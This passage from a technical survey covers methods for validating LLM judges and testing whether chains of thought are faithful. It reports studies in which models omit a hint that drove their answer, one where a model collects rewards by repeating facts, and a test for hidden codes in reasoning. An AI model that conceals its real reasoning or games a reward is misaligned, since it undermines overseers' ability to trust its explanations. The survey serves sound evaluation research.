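$$\mathrm{HTMT}_{ij} = \frac{\bar r_{ij}}{\sqrt{\bar r_{ii}\,\bar r_{jj}}}.$$

Here $\bar r_{ij}$ is the average absolute correlation between questions on criterion $i$ and questions on criterion $j$, and $\bar r_{ii}$ is the same average for pairs of questions on criterion $i$. If the average is 0.45 between two criteria and 0.50 within each, HTMT is 0.90, which is above the usual limit of 0.85. Dividing by the within-criterion averages has roughly the same effect as the correction for noise, so HTMT can show that two criteria overlap even when their raw correlation is modest.

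Feuer and colleagues combine alpha, HTMT and the cross-loadings into one validity score, and alpha makes up half of it. A criterion with an alpha of 0.95 and an HTMT above 0.85 still scores 0.5 out of 1, before a penalty for missing verdicts. HTMT and the cross-loadings are therefore more useful separately for judging whether criteria are distinct.

The five criteria explained about 74% of the variance in the overall verdict for GPT-4o-mini but only 10% to 13% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, even when Feuer and colleagues allowed for curved relationships and interactions. The low figure does not fit the idea that a single general impression determines every score, since the criteria should then predict the overall verdict well.

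Averaging could explain the difference. Suppose that 10% of the variance in each of two scores comes from which model wrote the response, that this part is the same for both scores, and that the rest is unrelated. Across individual responses, the scores correlate at 0.10. Averaged over 500 questions for each model, they correlate at

$$\frac{0.10}{0.10+0.90/500} \approx 0.98.$$

If the correlations of 0.93 compare models' average scores, the criteria could still differ a good deal from one response to the next.

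### Whether scoring everything at once is to blame

Since a judge's earlier scores can bias its later ones, Feuer and colleagues also had the judges score one criterion at a time. The absolute scores changed greatly, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. Feuer and colleagues concluded that scoring the criteria together had not caused the failures.

The test supports a weaker conclusion than that, because it covered correctness, conciseness and style but not completeness or safety. It also compared each criterion's ranking under the two procedures, but did not report how the criteria correlated with one another when the judge scored them separately. Identical rankings would have given identical rank correlations between criteria, at least across models, but rankings that are only "largely stable" allow those correlations to differ considerably. For example, if two criteria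 correlate at 0.93 under joint scoring, and each one's separate ranking correlates at 0.90 with its joint ranking, the two separate rankings could correlate at anything from about 0.29 upwards.

Rankings of models also provide little information about individual responses, where a halo effect operates. A judge could give each response nearly identical scores for correctness and style when it scores the two criteria together, and quite different scores when it scores them separately. Both procedures could still rank GPT-4 above a small model on both criteria.

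Sunkavalli looked at individual essays. Using separate calls halved the halo effect, with the median correlation across six inexpensive judge models falling from 0.31 to 0.16 and five of the six improving. This was an exploratory test on Portuguese school essays, so the size of the effect may not carry over to rationales. Still, the result makes it hard to accept that joint scoring is harmless, and the remaining 0.16 suggests that separate calls only partly remove the halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites Feuer and colleagues among its reasons for scoring criteria separately, although they concluded that joint scoring was not the cause.

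Sunkavalli's figures also show why raw correlations do not prove a halo effect: good writers tend to be good at several things. The judges' raw sub-scores correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, but the average correlation was only 0.26 after the statistical model removed what the writers' abilities explained. The correlations of 0.93 on Arena-Hard Auto are also raw, so some unknown part of them probably reflects real differences in quality.

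Summaries provide a closer comparison for faithfulness. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,600 news summaries that both experts and crowd workers had rated on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. "Consistency" here means not contradicting the article, which is part of source faithfulness. "Coherence" includes internal consistency, logical connection and ease of reading.

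The crowd workers barely distinguished between the four criteria, while the experts did. Since both groups read the same summaries, the overlap in the crowd's ratings came largely from the raters rather than the summaries. Two judge models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, scored one criterion per prompt. The correlations among their scores were closer to the experts' than to the crowd's, but neither model grouped the criteria as the experts did. Haldar and colleagues did not try scoring the criteria together in one prompt, so their results do not show how much the separate prompts helped.

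They also used a tool that breaks the judges' internal activity into *features*, each active for only some inputs. For each criterion, they selected features that were more active on summaries the experts had rated well, or on those the experts had rated badly. When they repeated the selection on two halves of the data, the sets for one criterion overlapped by 0.86 in Gemma and 0.83 in Qwen, compared with 0.62 and 0.40 for sets from two different criteria. So the models contain information that could separate the criteria. This doesn't show that they use it when scoring, because the selection relied on the experts' ratings, and different ratings would lead to different features even if a judge handled every criterion the same way.

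A low correlation can also be misleading. Gemma's fluency scores agreed with the experts' worse than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.419, but a simple classifier trained on Gemma's features reached 0.558. A score this inaccurate might well correlate weakly with the other three, and an evaluator who checked only for discriminant validity could wrongly conclude that it measures a distinct attribute.

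### How the choice of responses changes the statistics

Reliability statistics reflect the responses as well as the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) showed this with 210 short science answers, built so that the correct verdict on each of ten checklist items was certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave usable verdicts on 180 of the answers and was wrong on 4.72% of the individual items.

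Zhu then computed KR-20, the version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no scores. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. A judge that made no mistakes would therefore also get about 0.52, so this value is not evidence that the judge is mediocre.

In a simulation with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. When the error rate doubled from 10% to 20% and the answers also became more varied, KR-20 barely changed, going from 0.451 to 0.457. Clustered errors can also raise KR-20. The real judge tended to make several mistakes on the same answer, and scattering errors at random at the same rates would have lowered KR-20 from 0.522 to about 0.470.

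Zhu accepts that Feuer and colleagues avoid part of this problem because all four judges scored the same benchmark. The judges' alphas still don't show how the judges rank in accuracy, because clustered errors may have raised some of the alphas.

The correlations between criteria also depend on which responses are scored. If two scores share a general quality with variance $q$, and each also has an independent part with variance 1, their correlation is $q/(q+1)$. Among responses of similar quality, with $q = 0.5$, it is 0.33. If the evaluator adds much better and much worse responses, so that $q = 9$, it rises to 0.90, though neither the judge nor the meaning of the scores has changed. One of the model sets that Feuer and colleagues used ranged from OPT-125M, a very small model from 2022, to GPT-4. An incoherent response will lose on correctness, completeness and style, so high correlations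 were likely with these models whatever the judge did.

Zhu's remedy is to compute each statistic on correct labels as well. The same comparison would work for correlations, because correct labels for unsupported steps and self-contradiction can themselves correlate strongly. Evaluators without correct labels can edit the responses and check whether a judge's verdict changes only when it should, as *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recommends.

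### Two kinds of self-consistency that did not correlate

*Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) reports correlations that involve two of the senses of self-consistency. Its framework, RQEval, scores models on six dimensions. The paper applies RQEval to seven models, from the small Phi-2 to Claude Haiku 4.5, on four datasets: school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, yes-or-no questions and a synthetic set. Each model's average on each dataset is one observation, for a total of 28.

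RQEval's "consistency" score measures cross-sample agreement as the share of matching pairs among three sampled answers. Its "logical coherence" score measures a form of internal consistency. An NLI model checks each step against the next, and the score is 1 minus the average contradiction it finds.

| Pair of scores | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-sample agreement and correctness | 0.928 | 0.864 to 0.972 |
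| Cross-sample agreement and freedom from contradiction | −0.054 | −0.413 to 0.324 |
| Correctness and freedom from contradiction | −0.083 | −0.435 to 0.291 |

In RQEval, two scores that other papers would both call "self-consistency" were almost unrelated, and one of them nearly duplicated accuracy. RQEval has no score for hallucination or faithfulness, so its results don't show how either relates to these scores.

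The correlation of 0.928 depends partly on how RQEval extracts answers. The same program extracts the final answer from a response and puts it in a standard form before scoring both correctness and agreement. If the program misreads a model's answer format, both scores can fall. In an earlier version of the paper, Şenol and colleagues measured agreement by comparing the full text of responses, and its correlation with correctness was only 0.160. With the corrected extraction, it was 0.928. The names and meanings of the two dimensions stayed the same, but the evidence that they were distinct disappeared. Across the framework, the number of pairs of dimensions with a correlation below 0.5 fell from 11 of 15 to 6.

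Şenol and colleagues attribute the new correlation mainly to the shared extraction, but some of it would remain even if extraction were perfect. If a model answers each question correctly with probability $p$, independently each time, and its wrong answers never match, two samples agree with probability $p^2$. A model that is right 90% of the time gives matching answers in 81% of pairs, and one that is right half the time does so in 25%. Agreement can fail to track correctness only when a model repeats its wrong answers or when its wrong answers match by chance, as they often do on yes-or-no questions.

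The low correlations with freedom from contradiction are harder to interpret, because the measure is crude. It compares only neighbouring steps, so it would miss the contradiction in a rationale that gives Dana 12 pens in its first step and 13 in its third. A one-sentence response automatically gets the maximum score, which may help models that explain little. On the yes-or-no questions, Phi-2 scored 0.974 for coherence although only 52% of its answers were correct. Şenol and colleagues also cite earlier work in which scores from NLI models had a correlation of at most 0.453 with human judgements. If their coherence score correlates about that strongly with real coherence, and is related to agreement only through real coherence, a true correlation of 0.5 between real coherence and agreement would appear as about 0.23, which is inside the interval in the table.

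The 28 observations reuse the same seven models, so they contain less information than 28 independent ones. The datasets also differ in how easily answers match by chance. To avoid that problem, the correlation between agreement and coherence can be calculated from the paper's scores for each dataset separately. It is 0.04 for school mathematics, −0.32 for multiple-choice questions, −0.28 for yes-or-no questions and −0.01 for the synthetic set. None of these is statistically significant, because with seven models a correlation would have to be beyond about ±0.75.

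The two scores could also be correlated across responses even if their correlation across models is near zero. Hard questions might make any given model both contradict itself more and change its answer more often, which would produce a positive correlation among that model's responses. Weaker models might write shorter rationales, with fewer steps that could conflict, and still change their answers more often, which would produce a negative correlation across models. The two effects could cancel in the averages. Each model answered 975 questions, so correlating the two scores question by question within each model would be a much better test.

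## Experiments that change one attribute and watch the other scores

In ordinary data, two scores can fall together because the question was hard or because the judge confuses the two attributes, and correlations alone can't show which. An experiment can separate these explanations by comparing a rationale with an edited copy, so that the question, the writer and most of the wording stay the same.

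Suppose a judge's score for attribute $k$ is the sum of the rationale's general quality $q$, the attribute itself $a_k$, and the judge's overall impression $h$. If the edit leaves $q$ alone, the change in the score is

$$y_k' - y_k = (a_k' - a_k) + (h' - h).$$

General quality cancels out when we compare the scores before and after the edit. If the edit changes only attribute 1, then $a_2' = a_2$, so any change in the second score is a halo effect, apart from noise that repeated scoring would average out.

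### What a clean result would look like

If the scores were fully independent, each change to rationale A from the pen example would lower exactly one of them:

| Change to rationale A | Process faithfulness | Freedom from hallucination | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, but the model took 7 from a hint (D) | falls | no change | no change |
| Adds the shop on Elm Street (B) | no change | falls | no change |
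| Ends with 8 instead of 7 (C) | no change | no change | falls |

The bottom row is impossible under a strict definition of hallucination. A consistent source cannot support contradictory steps, so freedom from hallucination must fall whenever internal consistency does. Source faithfulness, which the table leaves out, would have to fall in both of the last two rows. Internal consistency, however, does not have to fall when freedom from hallucination does. The shop on Elm Street contradicts no other step, so lowering the internal consistency score because of it is a mistake.

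An evaluator can avoid the forced change by starting from B, which already fails a pass-or-fail hallucination test. Adding "the shop is not on Elm Street" can then lower only the internal consistency score.

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), an audit of judges of mathematical reasoning, uses two edits. One replaces only the final answer, which turns A into C. The other replaces the correct value wherever it appears, giving "12 − 5 = 8, so 8 pens are left." The subtraction is now wrong, but it agrees with the conclusion. The steps in this version agree with each other more than those in C, but one more of them is unsupported. Accurate scores for the two attributes should therefore move in opposite directions, which a halo effect can't produce.

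Judges that read only the text can't react to the change in the first row, so the edits described below concern the other two.

### Two conditions for a valid judge

Chen and colleagues require a judge to keep its verdict when an edit preserves the property in question and to change it when an edit alters that property. They measure *stability* as the share of property-preserving edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and *sensitivity* as the share of property-altering edits that change it. Both measures are needed because a judge that always gives the same verdict has a stability of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.

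They tested whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence, which is one way of being unfaithful to a source. They split this property into two axes. *Scope* is how many situations a claim covers, and *strength* is how firmly it is stated. In the claim "the method may improve performance in this basin", changing "this basin" to "all basins" widens the scope, and changing "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves" raises the strength.

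Three annotators checked whether each edit had changed what the sentence claimed, and confirmed 246 of the 288 intended changes. Chen and colleagues then had seven judge models grade the sentences, and chose each model's cut-off so that its stability was at least 0.90. Average stability was 0.945, but average sensitivity was only 0.319. The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.561, so it missed about 44% of the real changes. Most of the seven were small, inexpensive models, and stronger ones might do better.

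Sensitivity was 0.383 for scope and 0.262 for strength, a gap of 0.121 with a 95% interval of 0.052 to 0.189. All seven judges were more sensitive to scope, though one by only 0.003. However, judges noticed one kind of strength edit, the removal of a condition, more often than two of the four kinds of scope edit. The result still suggests that judges can detect changes to different parts of a single attribute at different rates.

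Harmless edits were hard to write. Chen and colleagues tried padding sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", but for about two-thirds of a first batch of 46, most annotators thought the padded sentence claimed something different. An evaluator who pads a rationale to test for length bias could accidentally add an unsupported claim. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) raises a related objection to the whole approach, that some attributes, such as the relevance of a summary, are hard to edit without changing anything else.

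Chen and colleagues also asked why earlier tests had missed the low sensitivity. They trained simple predictors on surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. On four public sets of paired responses, these predictors agreed with the official label in 55% to 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement with such labels is therefore weak evidence that a judge has understood the content. The highest figure, 67.4%, came from the human votes in MT-Bench, one of the two datasets that Li and colleagues used to test which attributes predict preference.

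### Eighteen edits scored on eleven criteria

The fullest published table of how edits change scores comes from Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (NLG is natural language generation). They had GPT-4 edit each of 1,000 texts, including summaries and paraphrases, in 18 ways. Judge models then scored every version on eleven criteria, one at a time. The table shows how far the average score given by GPT-3.5 fell on a five-point scale. "Non-contradiction" here means agreement with the source, so none of the criteria measures internal consistency.

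| Edit | Non-hallucination | Non-contradiction | Faithfulness | Coherence | Grammaticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds details to existing sentences | 2.17 | 1.18 | 1.01 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Adds a sentence at the end | 1.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Swaps people, things or places | 2.64 | 2.91 | 2.57 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| Replaces facts with conflicting ones | 3.41 | 3.68 | 3.49 | 2.91 | 2.78 |
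| Negates a statement | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Unsupported additions came fairly close to the ideal. Non-hallucination fell the most, while coherence and grammaticality fell slightly. Conflicting facts lowered every score, including grammaticality, which fell by 2.78 points although the edits were not meant to affect grammar. Human annotators agreed that the grammaticality score should not have changed.

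Faithfulness scores also changed too little in one case. Hu and colleagues define faithfulness to include non-hallucination, so an unsupported sentence should lower both scores. It lowered non-hallucination by 1.01 but faithfulness by only 0.19. GPT-3.5's faithfulness scores seem to have measured roughly whether the text conflicted with the source.

The size of the edits probably explains part of the contrast. In the published example, the conflicting version of a three-sentence summary changes a fact in every sentence, while the negated version changes only one. Grammaticality lost 76% as many points as non-contradiction after the conflicting edits and 36% as many after negation. A judge's overall impression may affect the separate scores more when a text is badly wrong.

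GPT-4 detected the intended faults better than GPT-3.5 but was worse at keeping the other scores unchanged. Telling the judge to use only the stated criterion produced small, unstable improvements. Scores still converged when the criterion was blank, which suggests that judges apply a default standard of quality regardless of the criterion in the prompt.

Nobody seems to have repeated these edits on current judge models, and the newer evidence is mixed. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found that judges gave similar scores across dimensions even when a response was objectively weaker on some of them. Scoring each dimension independently reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a judge's verdict on one criterion can shift when the response stays the same but the other criteria in the prompt change.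 But the two judges that Haldar and colleagues tested separated four summary criteria about as sharply as experts did. That comparison uses correlations between scores, which are weaker evidence than edits, but GPT-3.5's results may overstate the confusion in newer judges.

### Inserting one contradiction or one invented detail

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) come closest to the experiment that the pen example requires. They edited chains of thought about whether the behaviour in an image and a short text was morally acceptable, introducing one type of error into each: a contradiction, an invented detail or an omission. Two annotators confirmed the intended error in 95.8% of cases and found a second error in only 3.3%.

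That second figure depends on a narrow definition of hallucination. Park and colleagues use the word only for invented content, such as people or objects that aren't there, which lets them give each error one label. Under the strict definition, almost every contradiction added to a supported chain is also a hallucination.

Each of 800 people saw a single chain and was asked whether its reasoning contained a factual or logical error. People reported an error in 69.0% of chains with a contradiction, 66.3% of chains with a hallucination, 39.4% of chains with an omission and 15.5% of unedited chains. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 2.33 after a contradiction, 2.22 after a hallucination and 3.23 after an unedited chain. Contradictions and hallucinations had nearly the same effect on readers, but the question covered both kinds of error, so the answers can't show whether readers could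 tell them apart.

Six models also had to name the type of error. Across models, detection ranged from 70% to 94% for contradictions, 50% to 88% for hallucinations and 30% to 68% for omissions. A more specific prompt raised the detection of omissions from 31% to 79% with no increase in false alarms, while detection of the other two errors hardly changed. So an evaluator can improve a judge's detection of one fault with little effect on the others. Scoring every edited chain separately on all three attributes would have shown how much each score moved when it should not have.

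In *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026) rescored every edited rationale on several dimensions, including coherence and hallucination, but their main results use a composite score called trajectory value. This score fell by 27% to 51% when they inserted or substituted steps from another question, but by only 4% to 7% when they deleted key steps or multiplied numbers by 2 to 10. They conclude that reasoning is more sensitive to reorganisation than to individual factual errors.

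The composite's formula could produce much of that difference. It subtracts penalties from positive scores to get $S$, then converts the result to

$$V = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10S}}.$$

Hallucination has a weight of 0.6 among the penalties. A good rationale with $S = 0.7$ has a value of 0.999. If two-thirds of its assertions become hallucinations and nothing else changes, $S$ falls to 0.3 but the value falls only to 0.953. A drop of about 5% in value could therefore result from a large change in the one score that the edit was supposed to move.

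### Raising hallucinated content from 0% to 100%

Experiments can also vary how much of a response is edited. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, took 51 five-sentence summaries of customer-support conversations and replaced one sentence after another with a hallucinated version. One series altered a fact in each sentence, such as the price of a booking, and the other kept the sentence but added an unsupported fact. Judges scored faithfulness from 1 to 5.

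The table compares GPT-4's scores with what they would have been if they had fallen by the same amount at every step.

| Hallucinated sentences | Altered facts: score | Altered facts: if proportional | Added facts: score | Added facts: if proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.90 | 4.90 | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| 20% | 3.23 | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.18 |
| 40% | 2.26 | 3.36 | 3.15 | 3.46 |
| 100% | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.29 | 1.29 |

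The first sentence with an altered fact caused 43% of the total fall in GPT-4's score, so the score behaved like something between an average over sentences and a score for the worst sentence. The first sentence with an added fact caused almost exactly its proportional share of the fall. A score of about 3.2 could mean either one altered sentence or two sentences with additions, so a reader can't tell from the score alone how much of the summary is unfaithful.

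The rubric encouraged this difference by allowing a score of 3 for unverifiable information that did not harm the reader's experience. The percentages are also approximate because they count sentences, and a sentence with one wrong price can contain several correct facts.

Claude 3 Haiku's scores barely changed, and it still gave 4.65 when every sentence contained an altered fact. The score from HHEM, a small NLI model made to detect unsupported text, fell from 4.25 to 1.55 for altered facts but only to 3.27 for added ones. Jing and colleagues then trained a version of HHEM on examples of added facts, which improved its detection of both kinds of hallucination. Its final scores were 1.15 for altered facts and 1.08 for added ones.

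### Training a model against unsupported steps

Researchers can run the same kind of experiment on the model that writes the rationales. Nie and colleagues found that small reasoning models often reach a correct answer through steps that the source does not support. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 21% of the sentences in reasoning chains with correct answers were unsupported, compared with 41% in chains with wrong answers.

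Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward those sentences. In the standard method, GRPO, the model writes several responses to a question, and training makes the better ones more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, every sentence in a successful response gets credit, including the invented ones.

Nie and colleagues used HHEM to check each sentence $s$ against the source. The sentence gets $f(s) = 1$ if the source supports it and $-1$ if not, and its reward is

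$$R(s) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the final answer is wrong,} \\ f(s) - \text{penalties} & \text{if the final answer is right,} \end{cases}$$

with a minimum of −1. In rationale B, the calculation would earn a positive reward and the sentence about Elm Street a negative one, although the answer is correct.

The method also cuts a chain at its first unsupported sentence and has the model write a new ending from that point. If the original response has reward $R$ and the new one $R'$, the shared opening gets their average, $(R+R')/2$. Relative to that average, the new ending gains $(R'-R)/2$ and the old ending loses the same amount. With $R = -1$ and $R' = 1$, the opening gets 0, the old ending −1 and the new ending 1, so training concentrates on where the two responses diverge.

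The table gives averages over five question-answering datasets for the DeepSeek model. Accuracy is an F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

| Training | Answers the source supports | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| Full method | 79.8% | 62.3 |
| Full method without resampling | 67.2% | 54.3 |

The resampling seems to account for most of the gain in supported answers, since without it the model did little better than with no training. Answer-only training rewards correct answers, so its low accuracy is odd, and the comparison may overstate the new method's advantage. With Qwen3-1.7B, the difference in accuracy was smaller, at 73.7 against 69.9.

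The chains also improved. On questions about news articles, the share of unsupported sentences in the DeepSeek model's chains that led to correct answers fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. A different model, Qwen3-32B, judged the sentences, so the improvement isn't just a matter of satisfying HHEM. Answer-only training made the final answers more faithful to the source but the chains less faithful. Because source faithfulness can move in opposite directions in a chain and its answer, a score for one can't replace a score for the other.

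The sentence reward changed things it did not target. For example, the model learned to collect rewards by repeating supported facts. In one chain about which of two film directors was born earlier, it repeatedly restated who had directed each film. Such a chain can score perfectly for source support and internal consistency while making no progress, so the reward penalizes repetition and sentences that add no information.

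The DeepSeek model may also have hallucinated less about the world. Its score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 34.6 to 39.7, while answer-only training lowered it to 33.3. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 75.6% to 85.8%. These gains could come as easily from better general reasoning as from a specific habit of checking the source.

Nie and colleagues did not measure internal consistency or process faithfulness. The DeepSeek model's responses averaged 337 tokens during the new training and 1,027 during answer-only training. Any later comparison of internal consistency would need reasoning chains of similar length, because shorter chains contain fewer statements that could contradict each other.

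Changing how a model selects its responses can also improve one score while worsening another. On open-ended medical questions, Zhu and colleagues had a model write five responses and kept the one with the highest trajectory value. This raised average coherence from 0.538 for a single response to 0.565, but it also raised the hallucination rate from 0.523 to 0.539. The differences are small, and the paper gives no intervals for them. On a second set of medical questions, the same procedure improved both scores.

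## Tests of whether an explanation reflects the model's reasoning

Readers can't tell rationale A from rationale D by the text alone, so researchers test process faithfulness by changing the question, or the chain of thought the model is working from, and seeing what happens to the answer. They observe only outputs, so each test needs an assumption about how the output relates to the reasoning behind it.

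### Inserting a word that changes the answer

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) trained a helper model to insert words into a question until the model being tested changes its answer. The tested model then explains its new answer. If the explanation doesn't mention the inserted words, it fails the test.

Suppose a model labels the review "A brilliant film with a slow start" as positive. Inserting "supposedly" before "brilliant" changes the label to negative, and the model explains that the film starts slowly. The inserted word changed the label but is missing from the explanation, so the evaluator infers that the explanation omits a real cause.

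That inference can be wrong, because the new word may have shifted the model's attention to the slow start, which then did determine the label. The test also checks for the inserted word itself, so an explanation that called the praise insincere would fail unfairly.

The helper model found failures in up to 46% of examples, and adding randomly chosen insertions raised the maximum to 59%. These figures depend on how thoroughly the evaluator searches, since a more thorough search can only find more failures.

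### Adding a hint

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced the hint test for chains of thought. In the version used in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), a model first answers a multiple-choice question. The evaluator then asks the question again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks a different, randomly chosen option is correct. If the model switches to that option, a judge model checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

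In rationale D, the model switches its answer without mentioning the hint, and the evaluator infers that the chain of thought misrepresents the model's reasoning. The hint's effect on the answer is well established, because nothing else in the prompt changed, but it is disputed whether leaving out the hint amounts to misrepresentation. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that a model can't be expected to report a hint it doesn't recognise, such as a pattern in which the answer to every example is (A).

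With three small models, at least 80% of the switched answers failed the test. Nearly all failed when the hint was in the prompt's metadata or was a black square beside the suggested option. The judge's verdicts matched the researchers' in 80% of cases, but the judge found only 31% of the chains that mentioned the hint, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. When mentions are rare, even a judge that always answered "no mention" would usually match the researchers' verdicts.

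Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they respond, mention hints significantly more often than other models, across several kinds of hint. The result may also depend on which text the evaluator reads, since *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that a model's internal reasoning text may be more faithful than the response it shows the user.

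### Cutting or corrupting the chain of thought

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edit the model's chain of thought instead of the question. The table shows their four tests applied to rationale A.

| Test | Change to the chain | Result that counts as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Stop after "3 × 4 = 12" and ask for the answer | Still 7 |
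| Filler tokens | Replace the whole chain with dots | Still 7 |
| Adding mistakes | Write "3 × 4 = 13" and let the model continue | Still 7 |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the first step and let the model continue | No longer 7 |

In the first three tests, an unchanged answer after the edit suggests that the model didn't need the text. Paraphrasing, by contrast, preserves the meaning, so a changed answer suggests that the model relied on something else in the wording, such as a hidden code. Lanham and colleagues found little sign of this. The model generally returned to its original answer more often as they paraphrased more of the chain, whereas corrupting a code should have made it do so less often or made no difference.

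Researchers can also use early answering to score a single rationale. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) cuts the chain after each step in turn and has the model answer from the steps that remain. If the model already gives its final answer after two of five steps, the last three count as unfaithful.

This standard is harsh on easy questions. Most current models can solve the question about Dana's pens without writing out any steps, so rationale A would probably fail the early answering test even if it described the calculation accurately. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that chains of thought improved accuracy only marginally in the experiments by Lanham and colleagues, so the model may have been relying on the question rather than the chain. A model that notices and corrects an inserted mistake also gets the same result as one that ignores the chain.

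These tests measure whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, and that dependence varies with how the model is made to reason. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), corrupting the reasoning changed the answer most often when the model had split the question into parts and answered each separately, and least often when it had used an ordinary chain of thought.

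### Checking an explanation against later behaviour

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, ask for explanations that make a checkable prediction. In their example, Llama 2 rejects a CV for a software job. When asked to change at most five words so that it would accept the candidate, the model replaces a biology degree with one in computer science. The researchers then show it the edited CV in a new conversation, because in the old one it might say yes merely to fit the earlier request. If the model accepts the candidate, the explanation passes, and the evaluator infers that the degree was a reason for the rejection.

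They also asked models to list or black out the words needed for an answer, then checked whether the model could still answer without them. Whether the explanations were faithful depended on the task. With the largest Llama 2 model, the edits were faithful only for film reviews, and the word lists were faithful only for simple story questions and for judging whether one text follows from another.

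A model can pass these tests without any insight into its own processing. Llama 2 could guess that employers prefer computer science degrees for software jobs, and the guess would be right if its own decisions resembled those of employers. A model could also pass the blacking-out test by blacking out everything. Failing a test is even weaker evidence than passing one, because a different prompt might have produced a faithful explanation.

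The same kind of check would help with citations. In the example from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, by Wallat and colleagues, the cited document names Berlin as Germany's capital. This supports the model's answer whether or not the model got it from the document. An evaluator could replace "Berlin" with "Bonn" in the document. If the model still answered "Berlin" and cited the document, its answer probably came from elsewhere. Deleting the document would be less informative, because a model might use a document when it has one and its memory when it doesn't.

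### CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank wanted a measure that does not require changing the question's meaning. Their measure, CC-SHAP, tests whether the parts of the input that influenced the answer also influenced the explanation.

This test uses Shapley values, as Li and colleagues did for attributes, but here the values divide the model's probability for an output among the input tokens. A program works out the value of each token $j$, written $\phi_j$, by hiding different sets of tokens. With $N$ tokens there are $2^N$ possible sets, so the program samples only about $2N+1$ of them.

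The next step converts these values into shares, which can be negative:

$$r_j = \frac{\phi_j}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\phi_i|}.$$

An explanation has many tokens, so the program calculates the shares for each one and averages them. If $a_j$ is token $j$'s share in the answer and $e_j$ is its average share in the explanation, then CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j a_j e_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}}.$$

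It is 1 when the two patterns of influence match and −1 when they are opposite. Here are some invented values for rationale D, where the model took 7 from a hint:

| Input token | Shapley value for the answer | Share in the answer | Share in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (boxes) | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 4 (pens) | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 5 (given away) | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 7 (the hint) | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

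The score is 0.16 / (0.721 × 0.529) = 0.42. It would be close to 1 if the numbers in the problem had influenced the answer as much as they influenced the explanation, as one would expect with rationale A. So CC-SHAP can distinguish between two rationales with the same words.

However, CC-SHAP does not account for what the explanation claims. If a model rejected a candidate because of a biology degree and then praised the degree in its explanation, the word "biology" could contribute heavily to both the decision and the explanation, and the score could be high. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore call CC-SHAP a measure of self-consistency, though one closer to the model's internal processing than tests that compare outputs. CC-SHAP is also slow, taking about four minutes per example.

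### Eleven models, five tasks

Earlier studies had used different models and data, so their results weren't comparable. Parcalabescu and Frank ran CC-SHAP and the existing tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The table gives results for three of the models on e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The percentages are the shares of explanations that passed.

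| Test | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 2 7B chat | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 65% | 52% | 58% |
| Hint | 1% | 38% | 100% |
| Early answering | 53% | 27% | 0% |
| Filler tokens | 57% | 27% | 0% |
| Adding mistakes | 58% | 18% | 0% |
| Paraphrasing | 47% | 71% | 100% |
| CC-SHAP, post-hoc explanation | −0.11 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

LLaMA 2 7B's scores range from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. This range slightly overstates how much the tests disagree, because the inserted-word test examines post-hoc explanations and the other percentages are for chains of thought. But the chain-of-thought scores alone still range from 1% to 58%.

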